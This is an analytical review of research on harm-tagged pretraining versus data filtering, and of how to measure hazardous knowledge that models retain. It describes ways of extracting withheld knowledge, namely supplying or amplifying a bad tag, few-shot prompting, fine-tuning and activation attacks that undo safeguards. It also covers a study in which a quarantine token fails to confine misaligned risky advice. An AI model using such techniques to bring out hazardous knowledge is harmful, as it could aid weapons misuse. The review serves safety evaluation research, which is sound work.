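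Maini and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that tags must be added during pretraining, because adding them only in fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%. But the model in the last row also lacked the synthetic safety data, which alone lowered the rate by 19 points, and the two rows differ by 22 points. The comparison is consistent with an advantage for early tags but gives little evidence of its size. Korbak and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on this point because they changed the timing while keeping the corpus the same.

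The row for the safest documents is the only direct test of filtering. The filter was strict, keeping only documents that both classifiers scored 0 on a harm scale from 0 to 5. Filtering raised the attack success rate by 5 points, which Maini and colleagues attribute to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, filtering sharply reduced flagged output. The results may differ because the teams used different measures. Toxicity scores measure whether a model writes abuse, while attack success measures whether an assistant complies with harmful requests after its refusal training has worn off, and a filter can reduce the first without changing the second.

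General ability barely changed across nine standard benchmarks. The average score was 42.8% for the model trained on raw data, 42.7% for the one trained on the safest documents and 42.9% for the one trained with all the synthetic data. On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without supplying a text, the same models scored 35.2%, 34.6% and 33.3%, respectively. The published scores don't include the tagged model, and trivia questions wouldn't reveal much about its knowledge of unsafe text.

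### Web addresses as tags

A label can affect how much toxic text a model writes even if the label doesn't refer to harm. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called MeCo in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the domain name of each document's source before the text. They did not compute the loss on these names. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. Most of their tests used models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens.

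Gao and colleagues repeated the toxicity test of Korbak and colleagues, with the same classifier and the same number and length of samples. Starting each text with the address of English Wikipedia made the MeCo model's output several times less toxic than starting with no address. It also reduced toxicity in a model with ordinary pretraining, but by less. The ordinary model's training text presumably contained enough web addresses for it to associate Wikipedia with a certain tone. A suitable prompt can therefore produce part of a tag's effect in any model, and tagged training strengthens that effect. They show these results only as a chart, and they trained no filtered model for comparison.

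Their other tests bear more directly on knowledge. They gave the MeCo model commonsense questions without worked examples and changed only the web address in front. It answered 60.9% correctly after the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, an image board known for offensive posts. The weights were the same each time, so the choice of prefix can change how much knowledge a model shows by several percentage points, even on questions unrelated to harm.

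Leaving out the untagged final phase had a much larger effect. A model trained with addresses throughout but tested without them averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks, against 55.7% for ordinary pretraining and 56.7% for MeCo. The loss was concentrated in a few tests. On commonsense questions, this time with worked examples in the prompt, it scored 37.2%, while the ordinary model scored 64.8%. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so the model trained with addresses probably couldn't use its knowledge properly in an unfamiliar format. For the same reason, a tagged model whose training included no untagged text could appear to lack knowledge it has. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged, which may or may not be enough to prevent this.

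### Larger models in 2026

*Introspective X Training* used labelled pretraining to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, about 60 times the size of the 2023 models. It also applied the method to a 12-billion-parameter model that had already trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. The labels ran from low to high quality, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so this work doesn't replicate the toxicity experiments. Labelling the mathematics and code documents raised the 7.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 43.1 to 48.7.

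The result most relevant to behaviour came from models of the same size that were trained further on mathematics or code. When a quality label preceded the question, models trained with labels beat ordinary models that had used the same computing power. Without the label, they performed about as well as the ordinary models, so a test that omitted it would have missed the improvement. The researchers also gave the ordinary models the same labels at test time, so the benefit came from training with labels. Adding a label can therefore still change how a model performs at this scale. These experiments did not test whether a harm tag suppresses flagged output as effectively in a model of this size.

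Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studies training with abundant computing power and scarce data, and argues that filters that help at small scale may eventually produce worse models than no filtering. The paper covers low-quality text, and developers who filter out hazardous biology aren't trying to improve benchmark scores. But if even low-quality text becomes useful to large models, developers will have more reason to keep flagged text under a tag, and more models will have trained on it.

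### From output to knowledge

If a model gives a correct answer that it could only have learned from flagged text, it has the knowledge, but a model that doesn't give the answer may still have it. In the 2023 experiments, the tagged and filtered models both wrote very little toxic text, although the tagged models had trained on far more of it.

Unprompted samples are even less informative for hazardous facts. Ordinary models write insults unprompted often enough for a change to be detectable in 4,096 samples. But if an unfiltered model describes a certain dangerous procedure once in a million texts, the chance that 4,096 samples contain it at all is about 0.4%. The unfiltered model would look as clean as the other two, and retained behaviour would be undefined. To measure flagged behaviour on such subjects, an experimenter has to prompt the model for it.

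Flagged output can also overstate what a model knows. The placeholder email addresses counted as personal data, although the model needed only the pattern in the prompt to write them. Attack success has a similar weakness, since a model may comply with a request for instructions and get them wrong. The model trained on only the safest documents complied more often than the one trained on raw data, but it is unlikely to have known more about the subjects its developers had removed.

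The adversarial prompts of 2023 come closest to testing what a tagged model still knows about flagged content. But they also measured default behaviour, because the researchers put the good tag before every prompt and blocked the bad tag.

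## What filtered models still know

The behaviour-knowledge gap places a tagged model on a scale between a filtered model at the lower end and an unfiltered one at the upper end. Even the filtered model usually knows something about the flagged content, because filters miss documents, permitted text lets a model infer some of the removed facts, and a user can put the missing facts into the prompt. Three recent experiments show how much filtered models still know. They compared filtered with unfiltered models but didn't train a tagged one, so they help to fix the lower end of the scale but don't show where a tagged model would fall.

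### Missed text, permitted text and the prompt

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but a web corpus is so large that the other 2% could matter. The list and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 together flagged 0.94% of about 410 million pretraining documents. If those were the hazardous documents that the list had caught, it would have missed nearly 80,000 more. That is over three times the number of scientific papers the researchers later used to attack the filtered models, though an average web page contains far less biology than a paper. The test set also consisted largely of such papers and rewritten versions of them, so the list may miss a larger share of hazardous documents in other kinds of text.

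Fragments of flagged content also survive in the documents a filter keeps. Rathi and Radford, who removed medicine from an educational web corpus, found that only 23% of its documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, so removing those would leave at least 59% of the original documents in place with some medical content. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 could be prompted to produce some basic French because its English training pages contained occasional French phrases.

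The effect of permitted text is harder to measure. Rathi and Radford counted symptoms, treatments and virology as medicine but kept public health, epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy, and a model can learn much about disease from these. It can also combine permitted facts into one that no document states, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed using invented names. None of the three experiments separates inference from missed documents, so nobody knows how much each contributes to a filtered model's score. Planting invented facts in a corpus would help, because the experimenter would know everywhere they occur.

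What a model takes from a passage in the prompt is not latent knowledge, but it still limits what filtering can achieve in practice.

### A keyword list and a classifier

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text. The last 50 billion, used in the annealing phase, contained a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer material.

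To build the keyword list, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on biology related to biological threats, then discard those that were not relevant on their own, which left 6,178 terms. A document with two or more of these terms could go to a second stage, a small classifier fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier scored long documents in chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. The two stages together added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

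The "strong" filter removed every document that matched the keyword list, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing it removed only the documents that the classifier also flagged, which made up 4.96%. The two filters differ only in annealing, the last eleventh of training. To reach 550 billion tokens, the filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once.

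Both filters removed a lot of harmless text. The keyword list included terms as general as "bioinformatics", and by itself it removed about nine times as many pretraining documents as the two stages together did at a threshold of 0.5. The researchers chose to remove too much because they wanted to miss as little harmful text as possible.

They tested all four combinations of the two procedures on the multiple-choice and cloze versions of WMDP-Bio, and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Random guessing scores 25% on each test.

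| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords (strong filter) | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords (weak filter) | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

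The two versions of the test give different estimates of how much knowledge the filtered models retain. On multiple choice, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models 9 to 12, so they kept between half and two thirds of the above-chance score. On the cloze version, they kept at most 16%. The standard error is roughly 1.6 points for multiple-choice scores (868 questions) and 1.3 for cloze scores (1,076 questions), so most differences between the four filters are too small to interpret, but the difference between the two formats is large enough.

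Much of what the filtered models still seem to know is probably skill at multiple choice. The researchers had dropped the 405 questions that all three of their helper models could guess correctly without seeing the question itself. But those helper models had guessed 50% to 55% of the full set of 1,273 correctly, so they still guessed 27% to 34% of the remaining 868. The filtered models' scores were not much higher, at 34% to 37%.

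Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions does not explain why the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. The researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 such questions, after removing any that the keyword list caught. Both models gained about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

### Tampering with the filtered models

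The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP collection of papers, which includes the papers the test questions were based on. Scores rose for all models, but after the full 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. *Deep Ignorance* calls this resistance to tampering but does not claim full robustness, since enough good data would presumably teach any model the subject.

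Circuit breaking is a defence added after pretraining that trains a model to scramble its own internal activations when it processes hazardous text. The researchers applied it to the unfiltered model, which then did as badly as the filtered models or worse on the multiple-choice questions. A small amount of fine-tuning on the papers restored its original score. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biological threats also undid the defence, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

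Training on Wikipedia articles about other subjects is a better test of what a model already knew than training on the hazardous papers, because the papers also teach new facts. The Wikipedia articles teach hardly any relevant facts, so if a model's score recovers after training on them, the recovery must come mostly from knowledge already in its weights. The circuit-broken model had such knowledge, and the filtered models apparently had little. A tagged model, like the circuit-broken one, has trained on the whole corpus, but nobody ran this test on a tagged model.

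The researchers also attacked the models' internal activations, with mixed results. They optimised a disturbance until it produced correct answers to 32 practice questions, then applied it to the test. The attack worked surprisingly well against filtered models on multiple choice but failed on the cloze version. The researchers suspect that it had strengthened general strategies for choosing among options.

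### With the answer in the prompt

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information supplied by a user. The researchers had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers. Models were given either the question alone (closed-book) or the abstract followed by the question (open-book). Filtered models scored near chance on the closed-book version and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version. The paper suggests that the small remaining difference arises because the best answers draw on both the abstract and background knowledge.

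Filtering removed facts but left the model able to understand a text about them. Circuit breaking did the opposite, making it hard for a model to use the abstract at all, and combining it with filtering covered both weaknesses. Fine-tuning followed by an open-book prompt defeated every combination. The open-book result matters most for models with a search tool, although *Deep Ignorance* points out that someone who can search for the passage could also read it without the model. The ability to understand a supplied text could be useful in a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer could keep sensitive documents in a separate database and open it only to trusted users.

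### A third removed, two thirds left

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, obtained a much smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model fine-tuned to recognise such text scored each document, and the filter dropped every document above a threshold. The researchers drew on a larger pool of documents so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples.

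On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure, in models whose size Anthropic gives only as "medium". General knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss. Chen and colleagues describe the change as a 33% reduction relative to chance. The share that remained is

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

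Filtering left two thirds of the above-chance score. If the uncertainties are independent standard errors, that share is accurate to about 0.06. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the unfiltered model knew 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one 7.7%, so even the unfiltered model knew little. The two models' scores, which mark the ends of the retained-knowledge scale, are only 2.9 points apart, so a tagged model that gained one point on this test would gain 0.34 in retained knowledge.

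Chen and colleagues report results for several thresholds and chose one that preserved harmless abilities, so a stricter threshold might have removed more. They don't describe correcting for guessable questions, so some of the remaining 5.8 points may also come from shortcuts.

They also found that a filter can do well in testing and still fail. Their most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the harmful content. It reached an F1 score of 0.96 on a set of synthetic documents, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it as a second check on documents that the small classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting corpus scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the synthetic documents were too unlike real web pages.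 If that filtered model set the lower end of the scale, the measure of retained knowledge would be meaningless.

Chen and colleagues infer from how conditional training works that this form of tagging still teaches a model the harmful knowledge, which someone might then extract with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safeguards). They did not test this.

### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford tested whether a finer filter would leave models with less of the knowledge it targeted. The models they could train, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to know enough about weapons for a useful test. Rathi and Radford therefore removed medical content instead and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology.

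They compared a document filter with two ways of filtering single tokens. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each of them with a placeholder, so the model never processes them, even as context. Masking keeps the surrounding sentences intact, but the model may learn something about medical words from their context. Over a range of thresholds, token filtering with masking reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medicine.

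Their main measure is effective compute, which expresses a difference in loss as a difference in training cost. They plotted the unfiltered models' loss on medical text against the computing power spent on training them. On logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a line, which corresponds to

$$L = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the computing power, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. For a filtered model trained with computing power $C_f$, they measured the loss on the same medical text and read off the computing power $C_b$ with which an unfiltered model would have reached it. The slowdown is $C_f / C_b$. For the largest models it was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

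A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Rathi and Radford increased parameters and training tokens together, so each grows roughly with the square root of compute. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters. For document filtering, the same calculation gives about 330 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extrapolating the trend to models smaller than any they trained.

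Loss changes slowly with computing power, so a large slowdown does not mean that a model has lost knowledge by the same factor. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss only 1.56 times as high. The measure also depends on vocabulary, not only on facts. A model that never trained to predict medical words gives them low probabilities everywhere, even in sentences that contain no useful medical fact. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss on medical text favours a method that acts directly on that loss, so they also tested the largest models with questions.

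On two sets of medical examination questions, the filtered models scored around chance. On open questions that people commonly ask about their health, token filtering made answers at least ten times less likely to be correct, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-filtered models still used the everyday meaning of "cold" as low temperature, and gave thresholds in degrees. The document-filtered model did this too, but it had kept fragments of the medical subject and went on to list coughing, sneezing and a runny nose.

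Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical text until their loss matched that of the unfiltered model. For comparison, they applied RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's internal representations of a subject towards a random direction. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model, the loss-masking model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. The RMU model started with three times the loss of the token-removal model, but most of the excess disappeared within a few steps, so a high loss before fine-tuning did not show that the knowledge was gone.

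Filtering might leave a model too ignorant of a subject to learn how to handle questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. It had trained on medical words scattered through permitted documents, which may have made it harder for the model to tell health questions from ordinary ones.

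### How far the lower reference point moves

The choice of filter matters more on some measures than on others. On the same corpus, changing from document filtering to token removal raised the slowdown from about 30 to 7,000 and the number of fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery by a factor of nearly 9. Exam scores changed far less because they can't fall much below chance. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it only after 40% of training. Small increases in the classifier's error rate weakened the filter considerably. A low threshold could compensate for a poor classifier, but it somewhat reduced performance on other subjects.

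With scale, the two ends of the scale move apart. Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models' loss on medical text also fell with computing power, but with a smaller exponent $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the slowdown gives

$$\frac{C_f}{C_b} \propto C_f^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, a hundred times more computing power would make the slowdown ten times larger. A bigger filtered model would still have more medical knowledge than a smaller one, but it would fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size.

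It is uncertain whether this continues in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through, or from a few examples in the prompt, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't settle the matter, because its models all had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on relatively little text. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used open model that is only slightly larger, scores 64.6% on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, compared with 43% for the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. Filtering such a model's corpus could leave more behind in absolute terms and still remove a larger share.

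A tagged model's retained knowledge can vary considerably with the lower reference point, which is the filtered model's score. Suppose a tagged model scored 41% on the multiple-choice test where the unfiltered model scored 43%. Against a filtered model at chance, its retained knowledge would be $16/18 \approx 0.89$. Against the weakly filtered model, at 34%, it would be $7/9 \approx 0.78$. If the filter had left two thirds of the above-chance score, as Anthropic's did, the filtered model would score 37% and retained knowledge would be $4/6 \approx 0.67$. Whenever the tagged model scores below the unfiltered model, a filter that leaves some knowledge in place makes tagging appear to have withheld more than it did. Retained behaviour also depends on the filter, so the gap between retained knowledge and retained behaviour needs to be calculated with the same filtered model for both.

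## Tests by prompting

Tests that change only the prompt need the least compute of any test of latent knowledge, since they run the model on the questions without updating its weights. An experimenter can put the bad tag in front of a question about flagged content, ask the question with no tag, or leave out the tag and first show the model a few examples of flagged text.

A filtered model has never trained on a bad tag, because filtering removed the text that the tag would have marked. The score after the bad tag therefore shows how much a tagged model withholds by default, but a filtered model has no equivalent score. Only the two tests without a tag use the same prompt for both models.

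### Supplying the tag

This test reverses the default rules for the models of Korbak and colleagues. The prompt begins with the bad tag, and the program no longer blocks that tag during generation. Each tag covers one sentence, so a longer answer needs a new bad tag before every sentence. The model that Maini and colleagues trained with scattered warning tokens needs a different prompt, because a single warning before a question would resemble little in its training data. Scattering warnings through the question at the training rate, about five per hundred tokens, would match that data more closely.

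The experimenter can also ask the same question after the good tag and again after the bad one. The weights are the same both times, so a reliable difference in score means that one of the tags kept the model from using something it had stored. Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test with web addresses instead of harm tags. They used the commonsense questions described earlier and three sets of science questions. On the hardest set, the model answered 45.7% of the questions correctly after a trivia site's address, 43.2% with no address and 41.1% after 4chan's address. The model scored highest with the trivia site's address and lowest with 4chan's on all four sets, though on one set its score with 4chan's address was only 0.6 points lower than with no address.

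A program can also exaggerate a tag's effect. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, did this with labels for source, topic and quality. Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. They computed the logits once with the label and once without it, and combined them as

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{none}} + \gamma\,(\ell_{\text{label}} - \ell_{\text{none}})$$

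With $\gamma = 1$ this is the ordinary prediction after the label, and a larger $\gamma$ pushes the model further in the same direction. GPT-4o graded continuations of 50 health prompts from 1 to 10 on correctness and other qualities. A model trained with topic labels averaged 8.01 without the label, 8.26 with it, and 9.07 with $\gamma = 1.5$. The same treatment made no clear difference for a model with ordinary pretraining. An attacker could exaggerate a bad tag in the same way, but exaggeration brings out inventions along with knowledge. With a label for fashion blogs and $\gamma = 4$, the model said that Julius Caesar was assassinated because he wore too much jewellery. The experimenter therefore has to check the answers against a key. Exaggeration also distorts the model's probabilities, so it can't be used in tests that compare the probabilities of different answers.

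Giving a tag to only one of the models being compared can overstate what that model knows. The tag indicates to a tagged model what kind of text to continue, while an unfiltered model has to infer this from the question. Retained knowledge could then exceed 1. One remedy is to write the label in ordinary words and give it to all three models. Gao and colleagues did something similar with two models. They chose a suitable web address for each of ten benchmarks and put it before the questions for both models. The average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2% in the model trained with addresses and from 55.7% to 55.8% in the ordinary one.

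### Leaving the tag out

Without a tag, a model that predicts perfectly has to allow for every tag the text might have had. Its prediction of a continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$ is an average over the tags $c$, weighted by how probable each tag is given the prompt:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

The sum has two terms, one for the good tag and one for the bad tag. A flagged fact may have a high probability after the bad tag, but the bad-tag term adds little to the sum if the tag itself is improbable. The model can therefore score low on an untagged question even if it has stored the answer.

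The initial probability of the bad tag depends on the untagged text in the training data. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences untagged, so those sentences contain about the same share of flagged text as the corpus. If a developer instead tags only the flagged documents, the untagged text contains a smaller share. For example, if 1% of all documents are of the flagged kind and the classifier catches 90% of them, only about 0.1% of the untagged documents are of that kind. The missing tag then works almost like a good tag, so the test without a tag measures default behaviour a second time.

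A tagged model may also do badly without tags simply because bare text is unfamiliar, as happened with the model that Gao and colleagues trained only on documents with addresses. Leaving the address off 10% of the training documents largely fixed this. On the hardest science questions, it raised the score without addresses from 28.8% to 43.1%, about level with ordinary pretraining. An experimenter can check for this by asking the tagged and unfiltered models harmless questions without tags. If the tagged model does worse on those too, its low score on flagged questions is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

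### Examples as evidence about the tag

A few examples of flagged text in the prompt can do the work of the missing tag, because they make the bad tag more probable. Suppose 1% of untagged text is of the flagged kind, so the odds are 1 to 99, and each example is ten times likelier in flagged text than in other text. If the examples are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by ten:

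$$\frac{p(\text{bad} \mid n \text{ examples})}{p(\text{good} \mid n \text{ examples})} = \frac{1}{99} \times 10^{n}$$

Suppose also that the model would answer correctly 60% of the time if it assigned probability 1 to the bad tag, and 30% of the time if it assigned probability 1 to the good tag. These numbers are invented. The last column is the weighted average of the two rates.

| Examples in the prompt | Odds of the bad tag | Probability of the bad tag | Right answers |
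|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% | 33% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% | 57% |

The first example hardly changes the score, and the next two recover most of the hidden knowledge. An experimenter who stopped after one example would conclude that the model knew very little. The number needed depends on the starting odds and on how distinctive the examples are. If only 0.1% of untagged text were of the flagged kind, the model would need a fourth example to reach 91%. If each example were only twice as likely in flagged text, the model would need seven to go from 1% to above 50%. Reporting the score for several numbers of examples is therefore better than choosing one number in advance.

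A question full of specialist terms from virology already makes a virology tag likely, so a tagged model may reveal hazardous facts even when the prompt contains no examples. A neutral opening such as "My neighbour said" does not suggest that an insult will follow. The adversarial prompts that Korbak and colleagues used against their tagged models may have worked partly by making the bad tag more probable, even though a good tag came before the prompt.

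### What artificial grammars show about short prompts

The calculation assumes that the model infers the tag as well as the evidence allows. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested whether training with labels produces this skill. They used artificial text so that they would know exactly what information each label gave about it.

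Higuchi and colleagues generated text from context-free grammars, sets of rules that replace one symbol with two or three others. The generator started from a single symbol and applied the rules through five levels, and the symbols at the last level formed the text. At each level it picked one of two rule sets at random, which makes $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars. They trained small 12-layer models with labels, or metadata, that revealed none of these picks, the first one, the first three or all five. Half of the training texts carried the label, and the other half had blank placeholders in its position. The training loss excluded the labels.

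All models then had to complete unlabeled texts. A completion counted as correct if the rules of all the grammars together could have produced the whole text. The table gives the share of correct completions by the number of tokens in the prompt.

| Picks revealed in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
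| 3 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

With five tokens of prompt, the models trained on detailed labels failed almost completely. With ten, the model with three revealed picks overtook the model without labels. With 25 or 50, the model with all five picks revealed did about as well as the model without labels, and the models with one or three did somewhat better.

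The models that failed after five tokens must have known the rules, since the same weights produced mostly correct texts after ten. Higuchi and colleagues argue that labels left the models with little practice at inferring the grammar from the text, so they became good at continuing a text of a known kind but poor at recognising the kind from little evidence. In the models with three or five revealed picks, probes of the activations also identified the grammar at around chance after five tokens. The average next-token loss without labels was practically the same for all models, even at the early positions, so measuring only loss would have missed the problem.

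A short prompt can therefore greatly understate a tagged model's knowledge. This experiment had no filtered model, but a model that had never trained on these grammars would presumably complete almost no text correctly, so we can treat its score as zero. For the model with three revealed picks, retained knowledge would then be $0.072/0.810 \approx 0.09$ with a five-token prompt and $0.884/0.834 \approx 1.06$ with a ten-token prompt.

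The effect may be milder for harm tags. A good or bad tag has two values, like a label that reveals one pick. The model trained with such labels lost almost nothing on average at five tokens, though its scores varied more than those of the model without labels. However, the two values were equally common there, while flagged text is usually rare. Sentence tags in the style of Korbak and colleagues also differ because they are part of the loss, so their models were trained to predict the next tag from the sentences before it, a skill the grammar models lacked. On the other hand, half of the grammar texts had no label, compared with 1% of Korbak and colleagues' sentences.

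### The same pattern in ordinary text

Fan and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each labelled model, 90% of the training text had labels, and the unlabelled 10% was mixed in throughout. The labels were full web addresses, educational quality scores, or topic and format categories. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks of general knowledge and language understanding. For the last column, the researchers also gave the model a label that suited the benchmark.

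| Label in training | No examples, no label | Five examples, no label | Five examples and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 | not applicable |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 | 47.5 |

Adding five examples to the prompt didn't change the ordinary model's average, but it raised the averages of all three labelled models, and supplying the label raised them again. If the examples had mainly taught the format of the questions, the ordinary model should have improved too. The quality score is the label most like a good or bad tag. Without examples, the model labelled with quality scores was 0.9 points behind the ordinary one, and adding examples closed nearly all of that gap. On commonsense questions the label had a larger effect, raising this model's score from 41.0 to 44.3 when the examples were already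 in the prompt.

Most of these differences are under one point, so their consistent direction is more informative than any single value. Fan and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the benefit that Gao and colleagues had reported for their training method, possibly because Fan's group used different data and test software. None of the benchmarks covered flagged content. If the pattern holds for harm tags, a test with examples will find more knowledge than a question without them, but may still miss some that the tag would reveal.

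### A boundary that leaks

A developer might hope that a model will show flagged behaviour only when the tag is used. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to do this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a base model with 120 billion parameters and gave it a meaning through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The midtraining data contained 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave in a special quarantine mode and behave well everywhere else, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.

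They fine-tuned the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations, then on about 18,000 in which the assistant gives risky advice on money, health or extreme sports. In the risky conversations, the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation, contained the new token and told the model that it was in quarantine mode. They tested the model without the token. If the boundary held, the model would give risky advice only in quarantine mode.

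It held in part. On 280 new questions of the same kind as the training questions, a language model judged 21% of the answers to be misaligned, which here means risky advice. The figure was 49% for a comparison model that was fine-tuned with the same system prompts but not trained on the midtraining documents. For that model, the prompts spelled out the token's name in existing tokens. On six tests of broader misbehaviour, the average was 17%, compared with 41% for the comparison model.

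O'Brien and colleagues then changed the test prompt from "You are an AI assistant." to "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode." The new prompt used the ordinary English word "quarantine", not the token. They did the same with two other words.

| Word in the test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
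| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Including the word "quarantine" in the prompt raised risky advice back to the comparison model's level, eliminating the benefit of midtraining on that measure. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave 0.00 and 0.02, so the words alone did not cause the misbehaviour. All three altered prompts also contained the phrase "in … mode", which resembled the system prompts in training and may explain some of the increase. However, the results differed between the words, which suggests that their meaning mattered too.

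A prompt's layout can also act as a cue. In a related experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on scores for its answers. They rewarded models for risky advice that also followed detailed formatting instructions. Misalignment rose when they later added such instructions to test questions without the token. In a tagged model, a question format that is common in flagged documents might similarly make the bad tag more likely.

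This is evidence that blocking a special token doesn't block what the model has learned to do after it. But the study measured behaviour acquired in midtraining and fine-tuning, not factual knowledge from pretraining. A model needs few new facts to tell someone with chest pain to rest and take ibuprofen. Retrieving a particular fact that appeared only after a bad tag may be harder than reviving a general tendency to give bad advice. The results also varied with the model. At 30 billion parameters, the method did not consistently confine the behaviour even when the prompt contained none of these words, and at 550 billion its success was mixed.

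### When the examples teach the answer

The main confound in few-shot tests is that the examples may contain the answer, or enough for the model to infer it. If they do, a higher score shows only that the model can use information in the prompt. Filtered models used hazardous facts in the prompt almost as well as an unfiltered model, so their scores can rise this way too.

One control is to use examples that share the form of the test questions but not their facts. If a question asks which enzyme a virus needs, the examples can be questions in the same style about other organisms, drawn from the same kind of paper. These still resemble text with the bad tag, but they don't reveal the answer. Examples from a permitted subject, such as botany, show how much of the gain comes from the question format alone. Giving the examples wrong answers would also remove the facts, but it could lower the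 score by making the model more likely to continue with wrong answers.

The other control is to give exactly the same prompt to the filtered model. Whatever the prompt teaches, the filtered model can learn as well, and the formula for retained knowledge subtracts its score. The following numbers are invented:

| Prompt before the question | Unfiltered | Tagged | Filtered | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
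| No examples | 50 | 36 | 28 | 0.36 |
| Three examples from botany | 52 | 38 | 30 | 0.36 |
| Three flagged examples, other facts | 53 | 50 | 31 | 0.86 |
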